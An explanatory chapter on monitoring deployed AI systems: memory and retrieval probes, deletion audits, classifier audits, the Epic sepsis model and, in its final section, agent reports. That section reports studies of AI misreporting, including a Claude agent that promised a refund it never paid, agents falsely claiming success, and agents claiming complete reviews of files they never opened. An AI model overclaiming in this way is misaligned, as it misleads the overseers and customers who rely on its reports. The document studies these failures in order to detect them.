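There is less evidence from the live store. On 23 August, all 188 recalls carried placeholder identifiers. The repair shipped the next day, and on 25 August the store recorded seven recalls, all with conversation identifiers, which showed that the repair had reached the live system. Of the 60 plays recorded under the new release, 40 closed as "unobserved" without changing their posteriors, and 8 were still open. The other 12 were the neutral outcomes mentioned earlier, so no option had moved. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a proper test needs several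 operators, some weeks of use and a comparison with random choice.

### Known-answer probes

For a retriever or a memory store, an operator can check the effect more directly by putting something in and asking for it back. A known-answer probe is a test request, sent to the live system, whose correct result the operator knows in advance. The customer-support shop could run one like this:

1. **Plant an item.** Add a made-up fact by the same route that real ones take, such as "The lid of the Orvane kettle has a 19-month guarantee." Nobody could guess the number.
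2. **Ask for it by meaning.** Use different words where possible: "How long am I covered if the top of my Orvane breaks?"
3. **Check its rank.** If the language model receives three passages, the planted one has to be among the top three.
4. **Check freshness.** Record how long the item takes to become findable. Then change 19 months to 23 and see when the old answer disappears.
5. **Delete it and ask again.** Search for a second planted item at the same time. If both are missing, the search may have failed, and the deletion remains unproven.

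Faruk and Abdullah (2026), in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, ran 40 freshness probes of this kind on a small article service to which they had added AI question-answering. A helper program checked for new articles every two seconds. They sent each probe at a random point in that cycle, because back-to-back probes would have kept landing at the same point. On average, a new article took 911 milliseconds to enter the search index, and the slowest took just over two seconds.

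They could find 39 of the 40 items. The other had entered the index normally but ranked 12th of 43 documents, outside the top ten that counted as a pass. A monitor that read the index's timestamps would have passed it. The top-ten rule was lenient, since a random ordering of 43 documents would put the right one in the top ten 23% of the time.

The wording of the question determines which faults a probe can find. In a separate test, Faruk and Abdullah asked 40 questions about 20 articles. Search by meaning put the right article first for 38 questions, and plain keyword search did so for 35, all among those 38. So only three questions could have revealed that search by meaning had failed and keyword search had taken over. SuperLocalMemory also searches by keyword, so a probe that repeats the planted item's words could have passed throughout the hour when search by meaning was off.

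The probe should also read the answer users get. In two of the designs Faruk and Abdullah tested, the article service called the AI layer while handling each request. When they made the AI layer return errors, the service still answered every request with a success code, but every response lacked the AI-written part. Average response times fell from about 570 and 480 milliseconds to 7, so a dashboard of success codes and speed would have shown an improvement.

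### What a passing probe can miss

A few probes can easily miss a rare fault. If 1% of stored items have become unfindable, 40 probes aimed at random items will all pass about two times in three. The operator needs roughly 300 random probes for a 95% chance of hitting an unfindable item. Probing only freshly planted items can also miss faults, because index updates can damage access to older entries while new ones remain easy to find.

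A large search index can perform well on average but fail on some queries, because it usually saves time by comparing each query with only some of the stored items. Recall is the share of the true best matches that the index returns. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026), researchers tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99, then added and removed items without retuning. With one index, FreshDiskANN, 18.5% of queries fell below 0.99, and the worst returned none of the right matches. Its average recall never dropped below 0.926 at any step, so an operator who watched only the average would have seen a modest decline. The researchers were comparing FreshDiskANN with their own method.

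An operator can measure recall on real queries by comparing a sample of them with every stored item, which is slow but exact. This complements planted items because it covers questions customers actually asked. It can't reveal a bad embedder, though, because the exhaustive search uses the same embeddings as the usual one.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines systems whose document collection grows while the model and its instructions stay the same. In such systems, some answers can improve and others worsen while overall accuracy barely changes. An operator who rebuilds an index should therefore compare answers question by question, running each question several times before and after the rebuild.

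Probes that cover only information the system should have will also miss invented memories. To catch these, the shop can ask for the bank account details of a customer who never mentioned an account. The right answer is that the assistant has no such information.

### Confirming that a deletion worked

The simplest test of a deletion is to ask the assistant for the item afterwards. The result can be misleading, because the assistant may fail to produce an item that is still stored, or may answer correctly even though the item was deleted.

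An assistant may fail to answer a question even though the information is still in its memory. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each secret without stating it. They deleted the message that stated the secret, then tested a language model with either the results of the system's own search or every surviving record connected with the secret.

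| Deleted from a store that keeps each message | Secret recovered through the system's own search | Secret recovered from the surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| The message that stated the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| That message and ten more chosen by a language model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

The ranges cover four language models. An operator who checked the larger clean-up only by questioning the assistant would have thought that about nine secrets in ten were gone, when more than four in ten were still recoverable. The ten extra deletions would have been enough to make any of the secrets unrecoverable, but they often removed the wrong messages. Zhang and colleagues could measure this only because they knew which messages implied each secret. A shop can know the same about its probes by planting the supporting notes as well.

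The opposite mistake is to take a correct answer as proof that the deleted record survives. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studied models that look up facts in an external database. The models still answered correctly about some deleted facts when no equivalent record remained, because the search returned similar entries from which they could reach the answer. Planting an arbitrary value, such as a random code, makes this less likely, but the probe then can't detect leaks through related records. The shop therefore needs to test with both arbitrary values and facts that related records could reveal.

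Summaries are another place where deleted information survives. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a test agent a made-up secret, let the system summarize its records, and then deleted the original record. One direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. A matched agent that had never received the secret never produced it. The summary copied the records word for word, so the experiment shows that deleted information can survive this way, but not how often it does in real products. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted record, they recovered nothing.

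Their scoring program had the same kind of fault as the recall-health monitor. It looked for the answer in one field of the reply, but the instructions told the model to put it in another. For two of the models, Mistral and Phi-3, it reported no recoveries, although the secret was in 77 and 78 of 104 replies respectively. Also running the probe before the deletion guards against this, because a probe that misses an item that is still present can't confirm its deletion.

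*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) traces each leak of a planted secret to either the original records or the summaries and reports the worse of the two results. An average could hide an untouched summary when the records had been thoroughly deleted.

Fading doesn't delete records either. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, most systems forget by lowering the rank of old records, which the right query can still retrieve. SuperLocalMemory's trust-weighted rule is a form of fading, so even if it worked, a customer couldn't rely on it to remove her data. The system has a separate erasure function, which queries its keyword, date and embedding records again after deleting and issues a receipt only for the deletions it confirms. The receipt doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. In the team's tests, the fast search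 index for embeddings wouldn't load, so they checked the table of embedding records instead.

### Finding the stage that failed

A failed probe shows that something is wrong but not where. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of checks to find where. A language model takes each fact that the answer needed, such as a customer of the shop having closed her old bank account, and compares the original with what the system stored and retrieved. It then assigns the failure to the earliest stage that explains it.

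| Stage | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Is there any trace of the fact in the store? | No note about the account exists |
| Summary | Did the important details survive? | The note reads "Customer discussed her bank account" |
| Retrieval | Did the search return the note? | The search returns her delivery address instead |
| Reasoning | Did the model use the note? | The model has the note and refunds the closed account anyway |

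The order of the checks matters because a later check is uninformative if an earlier one has failed. The storage check accepts almost any trace of the information, so a lost detail counts as a summary failure. In one of the paper's cases, a character builds clockwork toys only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system retained that he builds them and that his focus comes in spikes, but it lost the threshold. The model then wrongly suggested that he might tinker with one at 5 out of 10. Without these checks, the error would have looked like poor reasoning.

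Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of links, did well on chains of connected facts and badly on questions that needed several separate preferences at once. Mem0, which stores short individual facts, showed the opposite pattern. A baseline that kept every conversation word for word could not make summary errors, but it had more trouble finding what it needed. A stronger language model inside the memory system generally didn't help, so an operator who upgrades the model after every failed probe may be fixing the wrong part.

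One *MemFail* test used long descriptions of people to provoke storage failures, but it mostly produced summary failures. Only Mem0 failed at storage in this test. An operator therefore can't infer which stage failed from what a test was designed to target. The same model answered the questions and judged which stage had failed, so the judge was not fully independent. However, it agreed with human labels on 98.4% of 364 classifications, and all its disagreements were between neighbouring stages.

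Other work examines when and where an error starts. *HaluMem* (2025) tests a system's extracted and updated memories immediately after the relevant conversation, before later conversations can obscure the error. *MemTrace* (2026) traces failures to single operations. It found cases in which Mem0 changed a memory's date during an update but left its text alone. A probe that compares only the text would miss this change, and the assistant could then treat an old address as current.

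*MemDoctor* (2026) similarly attributes failures to the stage where they begin, and notes that counting errors at each stage doesn't establish that one caused another. Establishing cause requires an intervention. For example, the shop can put the correct note into the store by hand and ask the question again. If the answer is right, the fault lay in writing the note. If it is still wrong, the shop can give the note directly to the model to distinguish a retrieval fault from a reasoning fault.

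Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that a benchmark such as *MemFail* would have found none of their ten faults, because the system kept returning plausible answers. This claim seems too strong for the hour when the system ran without search by meaning, since questions that depended on that search should have started to fail. It is more convincing for the learner, because a system that weights its searches without any learned preference can still find most of what it is asked for. Its answers may therefore score about as well as those of a system with no learner.

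## Observing classifiers and filters

A classifier, such as the shop's harmful-content filter, sorts items into categories. Operators can send test messages to the filter, but these only cover harms that somebody thought of. To learn how the filter handles real traffic, people have to judge real messages, including some of the thousands that it let through.

### An audit of the filter

Suppose the filter checks 10,000 messages in a month and flags 100. Staff review all 100 and find that 90 are harmful. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 90%. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%, because staff didn't review the other 9,900.

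To estimate recall, staff draw 500 of the 9,900 unflagged messages at random and read them. They find 5 harmful ones, or 1%. If the same share holds for all unflagged messages, the filter missed about 99:

recall ≈ 90 / (90 + 99) ≈ 48%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five messages. An exact 95% interval for the share of harmful messages is 0.33% to 2.3%, which means 32 to 230 misses and a recall between 28% and 74%.

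Finding no harmful messages in the sample wouldn't prove that there were none. If a share p of the unflagged messages is harmful, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: after n clean items, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. For 500 clean messages the limit is 0.6%, or about 59 misses, so recall could still be as low as 60%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the shop would have to rule out more than 10 misses, which takes about 3,000 clean messages. (The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, so it is somewhat too cautious here.)

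Reviewers' mistakes matter a lot in such a sample. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless messages harmful, they will report about five harmful messages in 500 even if the filter missed none. A second person should check every message the first reviewer calls harmful. Reviewers can also overlook harm when nearly everything they read is fine. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes this risk at a Renault car plant, where an inspector checks robot-made welds on a screen and the vast majority are good.

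When harm is rare, reviewers of a simple random sample spend most of their time reading harmless messages. Stratified sampling divides the messages into groups, samples each group separately and scales each result up to the size of its group. Suppose 900 of the unflagged messages scored just below the filter's threshold and contain 81 of the 99 misses, while the other 9,000 contain 18. Staff read 250 from each group. Each harmful message found in the near-threshold sample counts as 3.6 misses, and each one found in the other sample counts as 36. The typical error in the estimated number of misses is about 29, compared with about 43 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need about 1,050 messages to be as accurate.

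The shop can't skip the larger group, though. The filter's own score defines the groups, so any kind of harm that the filter fails to recognize at all will be among the low-scoring messages. Even if staff find nothing harmful in their 250, by the rule of three there could still be up to 108 misses among the 9,000.

### What alert counts, confidence scores and drift alarms measure

The number of blocked messages is easy to chart, but it can stay the same while more harm gets through, because harm that a classifier misses counts as passed traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) make this point about safety classifiers for language models in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

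Most classifiers also give each item a score that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the messages with a score of 2% turn out to be harmful. With calibrated scores, the shop could add up the scores of all unflagged messages to get the expected number of misses, without reading any. If those 9,900 scores average 0.2%, the expected number is about 20, but the audit's estimate is 32 or more. The filter is therefore overconfident, which the shop could learn only from the audit.

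Rare categories make this worse. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones, according to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026). Overall accuracy hides this problem. In the audit example, the filter is right about 98.9% of messages, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 98.1%.

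An input-drift alarm compares recent inputs with older ones and goes off when they differ enough. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that drift measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. A database fault that blanks out a whole group of columns may have little effect on a classifier, while a slightly outdated value in one other column may do serious damage.

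A classifier can also get worse while its inputs look the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) added artificial changes to a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of monitors that needed no labels (correct answers) detected every change that altered the inputs but, as expected from the ceiling on detection, none that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. The shop would have the same problem if customers began using a harmless phrase as a threat.

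An input monitor may score well without detecting the classifier's errors. In the Renault project, an independent laboratory used 11,000 photographs to test monitors for blurred, dark and overexposed images. The monitors caught 90 to 100% of the poor images, and 68 to 79% of their alarms were correct. But an alarm counted as correct if the image was poor, whether or not the classifier had misjudged the weld. The alarms are relevant because Kaakai and Raffi had found that the classifier's performance dropped sharply outside a certain range of brightness, but the monitors can't catch a bad weld that the classifier passes in a clear photograph.

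### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a classifier's current accuracy from old labelled items and new unlabelled ones. They all depend on assumptions about what has changed, and two are especially common:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs has changed, but items that look alike are as likely to be harmful as before.
- **Label shift:** the share of harmful items has changed, but harmful items look the way they always did, and so do harmless ones.

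Suppose the shop's filter flags 200 of 10,000 messages the following month, twice as many as before, and nobody reviews them. For simplicity, assume the shop knows only whether each message was flagged and treats last month's audit estimates as exact.

| Why the filter flags more | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: more messages of the sort it flags | 180 | 98 | 90% | 65% |
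| Label shift: more harmful messages of every sort | 190 | 209 | 95% | 48% |
| A new product has a harmless name that the filter takes for an insult | 90 | 99 | 45% | 48% |

The covariate-shift row comes from importance weighting, which weights each old item by how much more or less common its kind has become. Flagged messages are twice as common, so the 90 harmful ones count as 180. Unflagged messages are 1% less common, so the 99 misses count as 98. Under label shift, the weights apply to harmful and harmless messages instead. The shop first works out that about 399 harmful messages would produce 200 flags at the old error rates, then scales up the harmful messages from 189 to 399. In the third case neither assumption holds, and both methods would greatly overestimate precision.

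The flag count is the same in all three rows, so it can't show which row is true. Richer data can rule out some explanations but not all. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. This also requires assumptions about how the data changed that leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. No method therefore works under every kind of change. In one of the paper's examples, any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

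Some methods allow for more complicated changes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, for instance, lets the labels and a few input features change together, but that is still an assumption about how the data changes. Calibrating scores on new data or estimating the share of each category is no easier than predicting accuracy directly. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that the three problems are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two.

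### How well the estimates work

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple method called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a classifier was right about 94% of the old labelled items. The method finds the confidence level that the classifier exceeded on 94% of those items. If the classifier exceeds that level on 88% of the new items, the method estimates its accuracy at 88%. In their tests on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

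Accuracy is easier to estimate, but the shop needs precision and recall. Li and colleagues compared existing estimation methods with their own versions, which calibrate each category separately. They tested the methods on three image-classification tasks with unbalanced categories and 197 kinds of change, such as added noise or photographs from another hospital.

| Quantity | Average error of existing methods, percentage points | Average error with separate calibration |
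|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Recall | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

The researchers were evaluating their own method, and a version that combines several confidence scores did better. Still, an average error of 15 points in recall is large. The shop's audit of 500 messages has a typical error of about 11 points. The shop can reduce that error by reading more messages, but collecting more unlabelled data does not correct a wrong assumption.

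Leest and colleagues show how much the assumption matters. Their classifier predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, they increased the share of less active users. In another, a simulated database fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. They tried importance weighting and optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old labelled one and gives it the same label. Optimal transport therefore assumes that the customers are the same and only their records have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

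| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked very well when its assumption held, but was worse than no method at all when it didn't. When both kinds of change occurred, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues propose instrumenting the data pipeline to detect faults in it, then reproducing both kinds of change on the old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it can only reproduce faults that the instruments record.

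An observer can also use a classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu train small statistical models, called probes, to do this for a safety classifier. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. A monitor raises an alarm when too many verdicts look doubtful.

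In their test, they added kinds of harm that the probes had never been trained on and steadily raised their share of the traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had passed through since the increase began, roughly 420 of them of the new kinds. This is promising for a signal that needs no fresh labels, but the probes need labelled examples at the start and more for repairs after an alarm. Most of these labels came from a language model, although its judgements agreed well with human ones. The monitor can also miss a loss of accuracy that leaves its counts of doubtful verdicts unchanged.

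Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for deciding when to audit. Confidence-based estimates need particular care because, as Solozobov points out, they tend to overestimate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Sometimes events provide the labels, such as when a customer reports a fraudulent payment, a borrower stops repaying a loan, or a patient becomes ill. These outcomes are good evidence because they don't depend on the classifier's self-assessment, but they have three common problems.

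**Outcomes can arrive late.** A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a loan default may take months to appear. Solozobov notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. Evaluating decisions too early makes the model look better than it is. If customers report 60% of missed frauds within 30 days, a bank that evaluates last month's decisions today will count the other 40% as honest payments. The bank should group payments by decision date and evaluate each group only after its outcomes have had time to arrive.

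**Outcomes can be missing for some cases.** A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell from its records how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Customer feedback has a similar bias. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues warned that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

Expert labels can have the same gap. In the study *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, a specialist unit checked possible cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within hours. But it only checked patients flagged by one of six routes, which included automated alerts, positive cultures, doctors' suspicions and screening of everyone admitted to intensive care. The experts would not have seen a patient outside intensive care whom every route missed, so their labels can't be used to count such patients.

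**Acting on a prediction can change the outcome.** Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 20 of those 40. The records now show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if the doctors prevented more cases.

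The bias can also go the other way. Researchers often count a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt the doctor to do both, which helps create the label that makes the alert count as correct. An operator who has only the records can't tell which effect is larger.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A well-known external validation followed in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments, cites earlier findings of 33% sensitivity (recall) and 12% precision for admitted patients at standard alert thresholds. At those rates, the model would flag 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and miss 67, while also flagging about 240 patients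 without sepsis.

Epic, the developer, had reported better results, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 cases in total and got 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

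One problem was that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert based on that order. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still had the original.

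In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model gave each patient a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers ignored scores that came after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

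| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | Precision | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at all four sites. But the threshold varied so much between sites that one hospital can't safely copy another's. Even with a good AUROC, most alerts were false, partly because only about 2 to 6% of the visits analyzed involved sepsis.

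On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that time. The model could not have warned anyone about these patients, and counting them as misses reduces sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Results also depend on whether an evaluation counts patients or predictions. A patient may get hundreds of scores, and a doctor has to respond to alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted each prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. In Wong and colleagues' study, precision was between 2% and 4% when a prediction counted as correct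 only if sepsis followed within four hours.

The standard of success may also favour the new version. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the new version on that definition. The original had been developed with different labels. The new version also sent alerts during the study while the original ran silently, so only the new version could influence the treatment that helped define the outcome. The share of patients with sepsis stayed in line with past rates at all four sites, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind.

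To see whether the alerts came early enough to be useful, Wong and colleagues also compared them with the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among correct alerts, the median lead over the doctor ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. This is better evidence of usefulness than accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the alerts helped patients. Showing that would require comparing patients whose doctors received alerts with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

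### Choosing among the remedies

Such a comparison needs a held-out group, a random set of cases in which the classifier makes a prediction but nobody acts on it. The table compares this with other ways to get trustworthy labels.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | Main sources of bias | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Staff time, especially when harm is rare | Days | Reviewers' mistakes | Staff read private messages and may see disturbing material |
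| Held-out group | Losses or harm that acting would have prevented | As long as the outcome takes | Chance differences in small groups; staff who find out the prediction and act on it | Some people go without a warning or protection that might help them |
| Delayed outcomes | Low if somebody already records them | Days to years | Missing cases, and outcomes that the prediction changed | People may suffer harm while the operator waits |
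| Expert review | High for each case | Hours to weeks | Disagreement between experts; knowledge of the classifier's verdict; review of flagged cases only | Experts need access to private records |

These can work together. For example, an expert can review a random sample instead of only the flagged cases, and should do so without knowing the classifier's verdict.

A held-out group can be small. A bank could lend to a random 1 in 20 of the applicants whom its model would reject, then count each of those loans 20 times when estimating how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank would have to accept some extra defaults and should consider the harm to borrowers who can't repay. The estimate would be very uncertain with only a few such loans.

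In a hospital, withholding alerts is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help patients. Before then, a randomized comparison with ethical approval may be the best way to find out whether they help, provided that every patient still receives normal care. A hospital can also first run a new model without showing its alerts to staff. This lets the hospital estimate the model's accuracy on outcomes it hasn't influenced, but not the effect the alerts would have.

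The shop can check its filter's decisions without a held-out group. Blocking a message doesn't change its text, so a reviewer can still judge afterwards whether it was threatening. A random audit of passed messages can find threats the filter missed, and a review of blocked messages can find those it shouldn't have blocked. Neither check exposes customers to messages that the filter would have stopped.

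## Observing language-model agents and their reports

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, as the shop's assistant does when it issues a refund. A reviewer can judge a blocked message by reading it, but can't tell from an agent's report alone whether a task is done. Evidence of the agent's work appears in what it writes, what the tool returns, and records that somebody else keeps, and these can disagree.

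TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then decided that "every dollar matters" and never paid. A monitor that checked only the promise would have wrongly counted the customer as satisfied.

### Four records of one refund

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle paid 40 dollars by bank debit from the account she has since closed, and the shop uses the payment company Stripe. Four records are relevant to whether she gets her money back.

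| Record | Healthy reading | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | "Your refund is on its way" | Whether the agent called the refund tool |
| The reply to the payment call | Stripe has created a refund | Whether her bank will accept the money |
| The ledger entry | 40 dollars have left the shop's Stripe balance | Whether the money will come back |
| Her bank balance | 40 dollars more | Whether 40 dollars was the right amount |

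According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a customer usually sees a refund about 5 to 10 business days after the shop issues it. If she has closed the account, her bank may return the money, which can take up to 30 days. Stripe then marks the refund as failed and puts the 40 dollars back in the shop's balance. All the records the shop can see would look normal on the first evening, so a nightly comparison with the payment company's statement has to include each refund for about a month.

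Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method. Given the note about her closed account, the assistant should have arranged another way to pay her instead of calling the refund tool.

A refund marked "succeeded" may still fail. For some payment methods, Stripe has to ask the customer for bank details before it can send the refund. For these refunds, "succeeded" means that Stripe expects the money to arrive, and the status changes back if the bank returns it. Stripe also sends the shop a message, called an event, when a refund changes. It recommends that shops listen at least for the event that announces a new refund, but a shop that listens only for that one doesn't receive the separate event for a failure.

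The customer's bank statement can mislead too. If the shop refunds a card payment soon after the purchase, the original charge may disappear from the statement, and a monitor that looks for a new credit would raise a false alarm. With bank debits, she might receive the money twice if her bank is handling a dispute over the same payment. The shop can't normally see her statement anyway. A refund that hasn't failed after 30 days is good evidence that she was paid, provided the shop would have received the failure event.

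### Comparing the final state with the required state

Researchers can test agents more directly than the shop can, because they control the database. An evaluation of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Set up a database in a known state, with customers, orders and bookings.
2. Write a task and the state that the database should be in afterwards.
3. Let the agent work on the task, often with a simulated customer.
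4. Compare the final database with the required one.
5. Compare that result with the agent's claim about what it did.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applied the last step to 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2025. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by whether the agent's closing message claimed success, admitted failure or did neither clearly.

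| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success | Failures that the agent admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The 616 runs that ended with a false claim of success make up 36% of failed runs but only 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. An operator deciding how far to trust a "done" needs this last figure, which depends heavily on how often the agent fails. The messages were classified using phrase patterns, and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the classifications.

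In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the phone or account independently, and could presumably contradict a false claim. This may explain the low figure, but Advani offers it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain of this kind and had only 15 false claims.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark where older models such as GPT-4o operate simulated apps and can record "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, which made the recorded status useless as a monitor. In the other two, 75.8% of the failed runs that recorded a status recorded "success".

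An agent can reach the correct final state without following the rules. Advani cites research on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark in which 27 to 78% of the runs marked as successes broke required procedures. For instance, the refund tool could pay the right sum to the right customer without the employee approval that shop policy requires. The comparison also has to cover records that should stay the same, because checking only the kettle order would miss a second refund on another order.

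### Work that leaves no final state

Some tasks, such as reviewing a set of documents, don't change a database. For these tasks, the best evidence is the record of tool calls, which the program running the agent keeps and the model doesn't write.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The researchers planted defects in the files, which fitted within every model's context window, so the agents could have read every file. They counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent. A language model then compared each agent's report with the measured coverage.

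| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

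The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew there was more to check. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. A reader who believes a false claim of completeness therefore won't know that the agent may have missed defects. Requiring the agents to delegate work to subagents increased coverage, but 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

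These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Five tasks are also too few to represent agents' work in general.

Reports from ordinary use contain false claims as well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, or 37%. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a developer's challenge, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of those overstatements rested on real work:

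| Agent's claim | Genuine evidence | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 225 tests passed, and the agent uploaded the changes | The changes went to a different repository from the one the request used |
| The live service was "deployed and healthy" | A health check passed | The check covered an older version |
| A plugin "should start normally" | It started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program | It still hung in the real program |

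A monitor that counted passed tests would have accepted the first claim, and a process check would have accepted the second. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the third more accurately, by giving the result with the stand-in and adding that somebody still has to check the real program, so that the next person knows what to do.

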